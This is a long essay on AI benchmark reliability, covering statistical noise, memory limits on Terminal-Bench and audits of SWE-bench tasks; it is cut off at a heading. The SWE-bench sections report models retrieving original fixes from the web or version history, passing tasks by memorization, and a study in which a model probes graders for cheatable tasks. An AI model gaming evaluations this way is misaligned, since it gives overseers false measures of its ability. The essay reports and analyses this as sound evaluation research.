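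GPQA-Diamond, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 198 questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, gave it to one of OpenAI's open models under various prompts and temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With *p* = 0.77, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 points, so the 95% range runs from about 71% to 83% and covers Epoch's whole spread. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.2 points, so a 6-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

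This check is rough because Epoch used the same questions each time, so luck in the choice of questions affected every setting alike. But Epoch also saw scores vary over a similar range when it kept the implementation the same, which is more direct evidence that the settings made little difference.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so the subtraction removes much of that shared variation. The same mathematics gives the number of questions a test needs. In one example, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. The calculation contains a mistake in a variance, and the stated assumptions give about 730. With only 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference an evaluator could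 reliably detect is about 13 points. Ten answers to each question lower that to about 7.

The simple formula also fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a "clustered" standard error, which allows for this, on results from Anthropic's models. It was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points given by the simple formula. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

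Agents add another source of luck because they take many steps, and an early step can change all the later ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many papers claim progress based on a gain of 2 or 3 points in a single run.

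Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one searched for a particular piece of code, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other looked through the source more broadly and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, it takes about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, whereas Miller's formula covers the variation that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. A company with a different set of bugs needs to allow for both kinds of variation.

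### Errors that careful building would miss

Many of the worst errors in evaluation are ordinary technical faults that neither statistics nor measurement theory would fix. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some refused requests because of rate limits, which the test counted as wrong answers. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Broken tasks and servers that run out of memory are faults of the same kind.

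Random variation is different because careful building cannot remove it, but builders can still measure it without founding a science. *SWE-agent* (2024), which presents an early scaffold for fixing bugs, reports six runs of its main setup on a smaller version of the benchmark. Scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, and the paper describes the average as fairly stable, although results on single tasks changed a lot.

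The best evidence for the academic case is a type of error that people can find only by comparing evaluations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly, and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less. But safety benchmarks that shared a concept often agreed only weakly, and benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability.

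The clearest case was BBQ, a test of social bias. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. But its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so it may largely measure reasoning. A builder could check every BBQ question, repair the grader and run the test fifty times without seeing any sign of this problem.

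Desai and colleagues discuss a weakness in the finding. No bias benchmark is established as correct, so weak agreement could also mean that "bias" covers several different things and that each test captures one of them. In that case the fault lies in the definition, and careful building would still miss it. The support for measurement theory is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Wallach co-wrote both this study and the two 2025 position papers.

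In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ2-bench and had a language model judge whether the agent had handled each one correctly. The judge was highly reliable, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw the same conversation twice. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, only 56.2% of the time.

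In 11 of 120 hand-labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it was given the policy. Im found the problem by comparing the judge with other measures; a team that had checked only the judge's consistency would have trusted it. The check that worked best was a few lines of ordinary code, which caught all 11 by comparing whether the task required a change with whether one occurred. This check needs the benchmark's answer key, so a live service couldn't use it as it stands.

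### How far practice had changed by 2026

Evaluators have been slow to adopt these methods, at least in what they publish. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the model-and-metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and none had a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before they see the results.

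Independent repetition is also rare. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had scored the same pair, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Reuel and colleagues could count only what evaluators made public, much of it on leaderboards with no room for such details, so actual practice may be better. Some of the results also predate the 2025 papers.

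Newer benchmarks show some change. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can use business software, repeats its runs and warns against reporting just one. On one task, the same model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679, although the software started every run in the same state. There has been less progress on validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on agent evaluation, says that AI evaluators still give validity limited attention.

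Part of the delay comes from a shortage of tools. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, argues that Miller had already supplied the statistics but evaluators lacked a tested program to apply them. General statistics packages could do the calculations, but none could directly read the output of the two common evaluation tools the paper names. It says every statistical routine in the library is decades old.

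## Terminal-Bench: how server settings change a score

Miller's statistics assume that the models being compared took the same test. When an agent works on a computer, the computer is part of the test, so two teams can give the same model identical tasks and still test it differently because their machines have different settings. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much one such setting, the memory limit, could change a score on Terminal-Bench.

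Stanford and the Laude Institute, a research funder, led the first version of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2025 with 80 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Version 2.0 followed that November with 89 tasks in areas such as scientific computing, security and system administration. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for agents that work by typing commands. Each task has a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. An agent might have to compile a program, train a model or find out why a system is misconfigured.

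### Two settings for memory

The software that manages containers has two settings for how much of the server's memory a container can use. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the server reserves in advance, and the kill limit is the amount above which the software shuts the container down. Suppose a task calls for 4 gigabytes. If an evaluator sets both to 4 and a compiler briefly needs 4.1, the software shuts down the container and the attempt ends, even if the server has plenty of memory to spare. If the evaluator raises only the kill limit, to 12, the attempt continues.

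Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended how much memory and processing power to give each task but did not specify how to enforce this. Anthropic had used the recommended amount for both settings. While calibrating its servers, it noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used a more lenient hosting service, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

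### What six settings did to the score

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings. The strictest limited each container to exactly the recommended amount (1x), and the loosest had no limit. The model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Each *p*-value below is the probability of a score difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

| Change in setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
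|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% (*p* < 0.001) | No significant change (*p* = 0.40) |
| 3x to no cap | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
| 1x to no cap | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Increasing memory up to about three times the recommended amount greatly reduced container crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway.

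Above that point, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every rescued attempt had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the rise in the score. The extra memory also let agents succeed with approaches that need a lot of it, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

One of the tasks, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task rewards using little memory or making good use of heavy tools. Either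 is reasonable to measure, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects unless the memory limit is published with it.

The evidence for the total effect is stronger than the evidence for a turning point at 3x. With a *p*-value of 0.40, Anthropic could not distinguish a small rise from chance, but this doesn't rule out a rise. Anthropic reports no separate test for the increase above 3x and doesn't say how many attempts it made at each setting. Three times the recommendation is probably best treated as a working figure for this benchmark.

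Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It thought the pattern held for other companies' models too but had not tested this rigorously. It also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, ten times each. Scores again rose steadily with memory, but they were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory than at the baseline. Fixing a bug usually takes less memory than a Terminal-Bench task, so one would expect a smaller effect.

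Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both the guarantee and the kill limit for every task, and set them close enough that scores at the guarantee and at the limit differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee met this condition and removed roughly two-thirds of the errors. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard leads of less than 3 points with scepticism until evaluators document and match their settings. Its staff had also seen scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers answer more slowly, but they had not measured this.

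### Scaffolds and hosting companies

Epoch AI judges that the container and its surroundings have a moderate effect compared with the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. Evaluators can give every model the same plain scaffold, which makes comparison easier, or use the leading commercial products, which show more of what the best models can do. Adapting a scaffold to each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

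*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, deals with this by testing the scaffold and the model as a unit. It records the exact version of both and excludes services that switch between models without notice. With the scaffold held fixed, scores still differed by more than 25 points between models.

Evaluators have less control over the companies that host a model. Besides the cut-off answers and refused requests already described, Epoch found that every open model it tried on GPQA-Diamond scored differently from one host to another. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the more established Qwen3, and new models are usually the ones evaluators are in a hurry to test. These scores are averages of only four runs and include failed requests, whereas for published results Epoch normally keeps retrying until the errors are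 gone.

The format of the request can also change a score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies have a commercial reason to promote their own interfaces, so independent figures would be more useful.

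*Before They Can Solve* (2026), a paper on predicting how well a model will work as a coding agent after further training, reports an extreme case. One model scored zero when too many requests overloaded the system and 0.347 when rerun without the overload. Across the models in the study, scores changed more on the rerun when a larger share of the original requests had hit a rate limit.

### Repairs and version numbers

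In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on online material that had since changed. Eight gave the agent too little memory, time or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. In query-optimize, for example, the instructions specified code for one database system, PostgreSQL, but the tests required the dialect of another, Spark SQL.

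Most of the combinations of model and scaffold that the team reran scored higher on the repaired version. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, gained the most, at 12.1%. Several tasks that no agent had solved in version 2.0 now had some successes, and none remained unsolved, so at least some of those tasks had not been beyond what models could do. Many of the repairs started with reports from users. A corrected version of the benchmark made by Z.AI, a Chinese developer, contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs.

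Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced a harder set of 74 tasks, and version 4.0 replaced it by the end of August. For 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's calibration method by name. The team ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose a setting that did not affect the final scores. It also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a contributor to the benchmark, explains that some tasks had been failing because they were given too few resources for the work. Reviewers had to look at what agents did across the whole set to see this, because checking tasks one at a time did not reveal it.

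The two teams seem to have used the method for slightly different purposes. Anthropic wanted to prevent accidental crashes while keeping some pressure on agents to use resources sparingly. Terminal-Bench 4.0 appears to have removed resources as an obstacle altogether. The experiment shows where extra memory begins to matter, but someone still has to decide whether using resources sparingly is part of the skill the benchmark measures.

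Version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Two of the eight had become too easy, which the team defined as every latest-generation model solving them five times out of five. Models refused to attempt another two, two had publicly available solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The version number tells users what to do with their old results. It has three parts, as in 4.0.0, and the part that changes determines how much work has to be repeated:

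- *Rerun.* The first number goes up when the team changes what the agent faces, such as the tasks, the prompts, the tools or the memory. Old attempts are no longer comparable, and evaluators have to run the agents again.
- *Regrade.* The second number goes up when only the grader changes, for instance because a test was too strict. Evaluators can keep the old attempts and mark them again.
- *Reuse.* The third number goes up for changes such as corrected documentation, and the old results stand.

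Since version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, the agent has worked in one container and the grader has run in another, so the system can save the agent's output and regrade it later. Regrading saves a lot of money because it avoids running the agent again, and a full run of Claude Sonnet 5 on the version 4.0 leaderboard used 21.6 billion tokens. Changing the memory available to the agent does count as a reason to rerun. If Anthropic's result is right, it should, because an agent with more memory may succeed in a different way.

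### Research without a theory

Anthropic's experiment began as troubleshooting, and the company published it on its engineering blog. Finding the setting that was killing its containers would have been enough to fix the problem, but the team went on to vary one factor while holding the others constant, test the differences for significance and try a second benchmark. The result was also uncertain beforehand. Up to 3x, fewer crashes did not raise the score, which a reasonable person might not have predicted. By the OECD's criteria of novelty and uncertainty, this part of the work looks like research, although it offers no theory of how agents use memory.

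Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, spent much of his second career studying work of this kind. His book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) includes a case study of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. They tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel, systematically varying blade shape, air speed and rotation speed (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, Durand wrote that one purpose was to produce design data from models spread fairly evenly over the range of possible propellers.

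Engineers could not yet get these figures reliably from theory. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* calls the corrections the theory needed "far from satisfactory". The measurements were useful anyway, and aircraft designers relied on the catalogue for years. The measurements also helped theorists check the usual physical explanation of how a propeller works, as in *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*.

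Vincenti called the method parameter variation. An engineer measures how a device performs, changes one of the quantities that define the device or its surroundings, and measures again. This can solve a practical problem that no one fully understands yet. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, adds that research engineers do rather different work from design engineers. Research engineers produce knowledge much as scientists do, but the needs of engineering practice determine what they study. He calls this work "engineering science".

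Anthropic's comparison of six settings is an example of parameter variation, but it is much less extensive than the propeller tests, which covered several quantities over ten years and produced numbers that a designer could look up. Anthropic's post doesn't give the right memory limit for a new benchmark, so an evaluator has to repeat the calibration.

A closer parallel is the engine cover, or cowling, that the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) developed in the late 1920s. According to Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, the engineer Fred Weick had learned the method from Durand and Lesley's work. Weick's team tested ten designs, ranging from a bare engine to a fully enclosed one. The enclosed design raised one aircraft's top speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour but made no difference on the wing engines of a three-engined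 Fokker. The team then tried the engine housing in 21 positions and found that it worked best directly in line with the wing. Every type of aircraft needed its own fitting, so little besides the procedure carried over from one to the next.

The cowling also set off an argument about labels. When the NACA won a trophy for it, President Hoover praised the committee's scientific research. Frank Tichenor, editor of *Aero Digest*, objected that the cowling was mere development and that Congress had given the NACA its money for science. The committee's defenders replied that research can have a practical object and still be scientific. Hansen thinks both sides missed the point, because the cowling was an engineering achievement and deserved credit as one. But the NACA's funding was insecure, and the public and Congress respected the word "science".

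People used Anthropic's experiment even though Anthropic didn't call it science, but the engineering label may have affected how it was written up. The post doesn't give the number of attempts at each setting or name the significance test, and reviewers at a scientific conference would probably have asked for both.

### How long the findings last

The main objection to counting such work as research is that its findings apply only to one setup and soon go out of date. The 3x figure came from one company's servers and a set of 89 tasks. About nine months after those tasks came out, the benchmark had advanced two major versions. On SWE-bench, five times the memory had only about a quarter of the effect that lifting the cap had on Terminal-Bench. Vincenti himself cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that such knowledge is of no interest once people stop using the device it concerns.

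Parameter variation also does not explain its results. Hansen reports that the NACA's cowling work stalled in the early 1930s until a more analytical approach answered the basic questions that years of testing had left open. Similarly, evaluators can measure how a memory limit affects scores on an existing benchmark, but they have no theory to predict its effect on the next one.

Vincenti gives the example of the Britannia Bridge, which British engineers designed in the 1840s to carry trains through two enormous iron boxes across a strait in Wales. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, he calls the design a failure in a sense, because it used too much material and engineers built only a few others like it. But tests for the bridge had taught its engineers how thin iron plates buckle under compression, and others used that knowledge for cranes, ships' hulls and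 eventually aircraft.

In Anthropic's case, the multiplier is the part most likely to become outdated. The distinction between the resources a container is guaranteed and the limit at which it is killed should matter for as long as evaluators use containers, and the calibration procedure has already been reused on newer tasks than those it was devised for. However, the evidence that the procedure works for other teams is weaker than it looks, because the Terminal-Bench team credits Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, with both devising the method and running the calibration experiments for version 4.0. A better test would be for a team with no connection to Segato to apply the procedure to a different benchmark and report whether it worked.

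## SWE-bench: what audits of a coding benchmark found

Some Terminal-Bench tasks had instructions that did not match their tests. This mismatch was the main fault in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents must change real software. It arises because the makers build their tasks from changes that programmers have already made.

### How a past change becomes a task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report a bug by opening an "issue". Someone who fixes it submits a pull request, a proposed change that often includes tests. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, each made from an issue and the pull request that fixed it. The AI agent gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

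As with the login bug, an attempt has to pass the new tests that came with the programmer's fix without breaking the older ones (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

This gives the benchmark's makers real problems with ready-made graders, but the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The project's programmers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in the pull request discussion. An agent that makes the setting work fails the test, though it has arguably fixed the reported bug. An agent that guesses the plan but words the warning differently also fails.

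### From SWE-bench to Verified, and from Verified to Pro

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on August 13, 2024, with the original benchmark's authors. It hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks, assigned three to each task, and dropped a task if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks did not fully explain the increase.

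The screening also narrowed what the benchmark measured. Epoch AI notes that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the remaining fixes in under an hour, and that the selection favours clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, unlike most issues engineers get.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

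Models were also passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework the task came from. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Such memorization helps most on vague tasks, where a model without it has to guess.

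OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent most of the known problems. They took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which they expected to deter companies from training on the code. They left out trivial edits, so the average fix covers 107 lines in four files. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, gave the names of the functions the tests would call. Annotators also removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant. GPT-5 had the top score at release, 23.3%.

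The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged readers not to follow it. Its author had audited 100 random Pro tasks, with Claude doing much of the analysis, and found many whose tests barely checked the required feature. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation four and a half months later.

### The audit of Pro

OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on July 8, 2026, after the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times for each task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken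 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the human review, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

It sorted the faults into four kinds but gave an example from Pro only for misleading prompts. The examples below of strict tests and underspecified prompts come from its audit of Verified, which called them "narrow" and "wide" tests. The low-coverage example comes from the LessWrong audit.

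- *Overly strict tests* reject working solutions because of details the task never specified. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't mention that name, so a solution that calls the function something else fails.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce. One pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with a function. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
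- *Low-coverage tests* let incomplete work pass. A task from NodeBB, which is forum software, asks for registration by invitation without an email address. Both tests supply an email address anyway.
- *Misleading prompts* point the model towards the wrong behaviour. A task about tables of contents, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces to the OpenLibrary project, shows one space at the start of a line. The hidden tests require two.

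The number of broken tasks could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The two reviews were not fully independent, since the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the scores. A score of 80.3% means the best model passed 587 tasks. If 249 of the 731 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common label was low coverage, which leaves at least 36 passed tasks whose faults should have counted against the model. A model can sometimes pass such tasks by guessing what a hidden test requires from nearby code, or by finding the answer.

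### Scores with the answers out of reach

Agents working on SWE-bench Pro tasks could often look up the original fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) reported tests by Cursor, a company that makes coding software. An auditing agent read all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found it in the project's version history, which came with the task and included changes made after the fix. Cursor then deleted the history and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages.

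*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) closed the same routes and two others. It hid answer files that agents could reach on the local disk and disguised task names that gave away the target.

| Model | Tested by | Usual setup | Answers closed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | Jain | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | 74.7% | 54.0% |
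| GLM-5.2 | Zheng and colleagues | 78.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 50.0% | 49.1% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's tests. Because models differ in how often they look up answers, the leak distorted comparisons between models as well as their scores. GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 29 points in the usual setup and by 8 when the models could not access the answers. Cursor has an interest in these results because it prefers its own private benchmark, but the largest drop it measured was for its own model, Composer.

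Jain also reports that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Yet its score fell by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without retrieving it. A sensible programmer would also look up an existing fix. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow this, as long as the evaluators have decided that it is part of what they want to measure.

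### Careless building or a bad assumption

Some of these faults came from carelessness. Anyone who compared the OpenLibrary description with its tests would have seen the extra space. The version history leak was a similar oversight. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a later revision of the benchmark, the same leak had already turned up in the original SWE-bench, and Cursor removed it by deleting one folder and starting a fresh history.

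The tests from scikit-learn, pylint and sympy, by contrast, were fine in their original projects, where they checked a known change for people who could see it. The mistake was to assume that a test written for one solution can define success for every solution. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in July, adding that issues and pull requests often come out of long conversations and don't form self-contained tasks.

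The NodeBB task shows how Pro's quality checks relied on this assumption. Deng and colleagues required a task's tests to fail on the old code and pass once the original fix was applied. The LessWrong author guesses that NodeBB's programmers had only adjusted existing tests to fit a function's new inputs. Such tests would fail on the old code, because it cannot accept the new inputs, and pass on the new code without testing the feature, so a team could run this check correctly and still accept the task.

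A task from flipt, another project in Pro, falls somewhere in between. Flipt's programmers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and they corrected it later. Pro uses the tests from before the correction, so a correct answer fails. Careful reading would have caught this, but only if the reader doubted that the project's accepted code was right.

The 102 tasks that Zheng and colleagues corrected give a rough idea of how common each fault is. Of these, 75 had overly narrow tests, 22 had misleading descriptions, three had tests that were too broad and two were corrupted. If narrow tests mostly come from the assumption, so do about three-quarters of these faults. However, the team started from problems that people had reported, and people are more likely to complain when a correct answer fails than when a wrong one passes, so the count of overly broad tests is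 probably too low.

Three developers had approved every task in Verified, but six engineers later found 82 of them faulty. Pro addressed the problem more directly with written requirements, but the LessWrong audit found that these often dictated details of the original solution that the tests never checked. A longer list of requirements makes the grading fairer but turns the task into following a specification, which is a different skill from working out a fix. Choosing which skill the benchmark should measure is a question of construct validity.

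Even a perfect set of tests would leave out part of what programmers care about. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI agents, judged by hand whether a project could accept agents' pull requests without substantial extra work. Its reviewers considered, for example, whether the agent had written adequate tests of its own, which SWE-bench's hidden tests don't measure.

Another option is to write new tasks instead of reusing past changes. DeepSWE, a benchmark that the company Datacurve released in May 2026, has 113 original tasks. According to AI Engineer (2026), Datacurve commissioned them so that agents would have no published solution to find. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve also audited Pro and found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, but its figure is close to OpenAI's.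 In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, which raised the score of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent from 65 to 76.

OpenAI lists the February audit under research on its website. Most of the work was engineers reading code and tests, which looks like quality control. But the audit also produced knowledge that was useful elsewhere. Its fault categories were used again for Pro, and its warning about tests from pull requests applies to any benchmark built this way.

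### AI agents as builders and checkers

Agents already do a good deal of this checking. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agent-assisted review's categories in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement about the kind of fault, and OpenAI did not correct it for chance. The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests, which were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Low coverage inflates scores, so an audit by agents alone might leave them too high.

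Agents seem to do better when their job is to break a test. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to get wrong answers past the graders of several new benchmarks. Experts had audited every task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* before its release in October 2026, but 23 of 100 V2 tasks turned out to be wrong or open to such cheating. The paper supplies a tested repair for each. One of its audits cost $2.51. At that price a team can attack its own graders every time it changes them, which would be impractical with 93 developers.

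Building benchmarks is also getting faster, though by less. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, guessed when pressed that AI roughly doubles the speed of the work, but stressed that people are bad at estimating this. He and Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, favour releasing small trial versions early, as software developers do. A builder can start by giving an existing agent one task by hand and seeing how far it gets. For Epoch's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, Burnham said the bottleneck was "having the idea for the problem".

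If building keeps getting easier and AI doesn't get equally good at choosing what to measure, that choice should account for more of the value. Baig, Joren and Benton tested something close to this ability in *TASTE* (August 2026). They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, experienced researchers would prefer. Researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which the raters were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The team estimates that human researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance.

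Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

However, *TASTE* is weak evidence that choosing questions will stay a human job. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The labels reflect what researchers liked, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little room to think and no web search. Fable 5 was also better at choosing between questions than between two ways of answering the same one, though the sample is tiny. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right.

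Before the study's discussions, researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time, close to the roughly 50% that coin tosses would give. If the value does move to choosing questions, employers and funders will have trouble telling who has good judgement.

Epoch's experience also supports the idea less than it first seems to. Burnham's missing ideas were for individual mathematics problems that are unsolved, interesting and possible to check automatically. Finding such problems is task writing, which is part of building a benchmark. Adamczewski expects benchmarks to cost more as models improve, because the tasks have to be more impressive, and said that three engineers would have greatly sped up a recent coding benchmark. Stronger models also create new work for builders. Cursor had to seal off the answers for Opus 4.8, but doing so made almost no difference for Opus 4.6.

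SWE-bench reduced the effort of building a benchmark by taking thousands of tasks, and the tests that grade them, from work other people had already done. Its aim, to measure a model's ability to fix real software, has hardly changed since 2023. Most of the work since then has gone into finding out which of the borrowed tests can measure this ability.

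## METR's time horizon: a research idea that depends on task building

SWE-bench's tasks and tests came from finished work. METR mostly uses tasks that people designed for evaluations, and it pays skilled professionals to attempt them to estimate how long each one takes. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

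Few evaluation results are as widely known as METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### The curve

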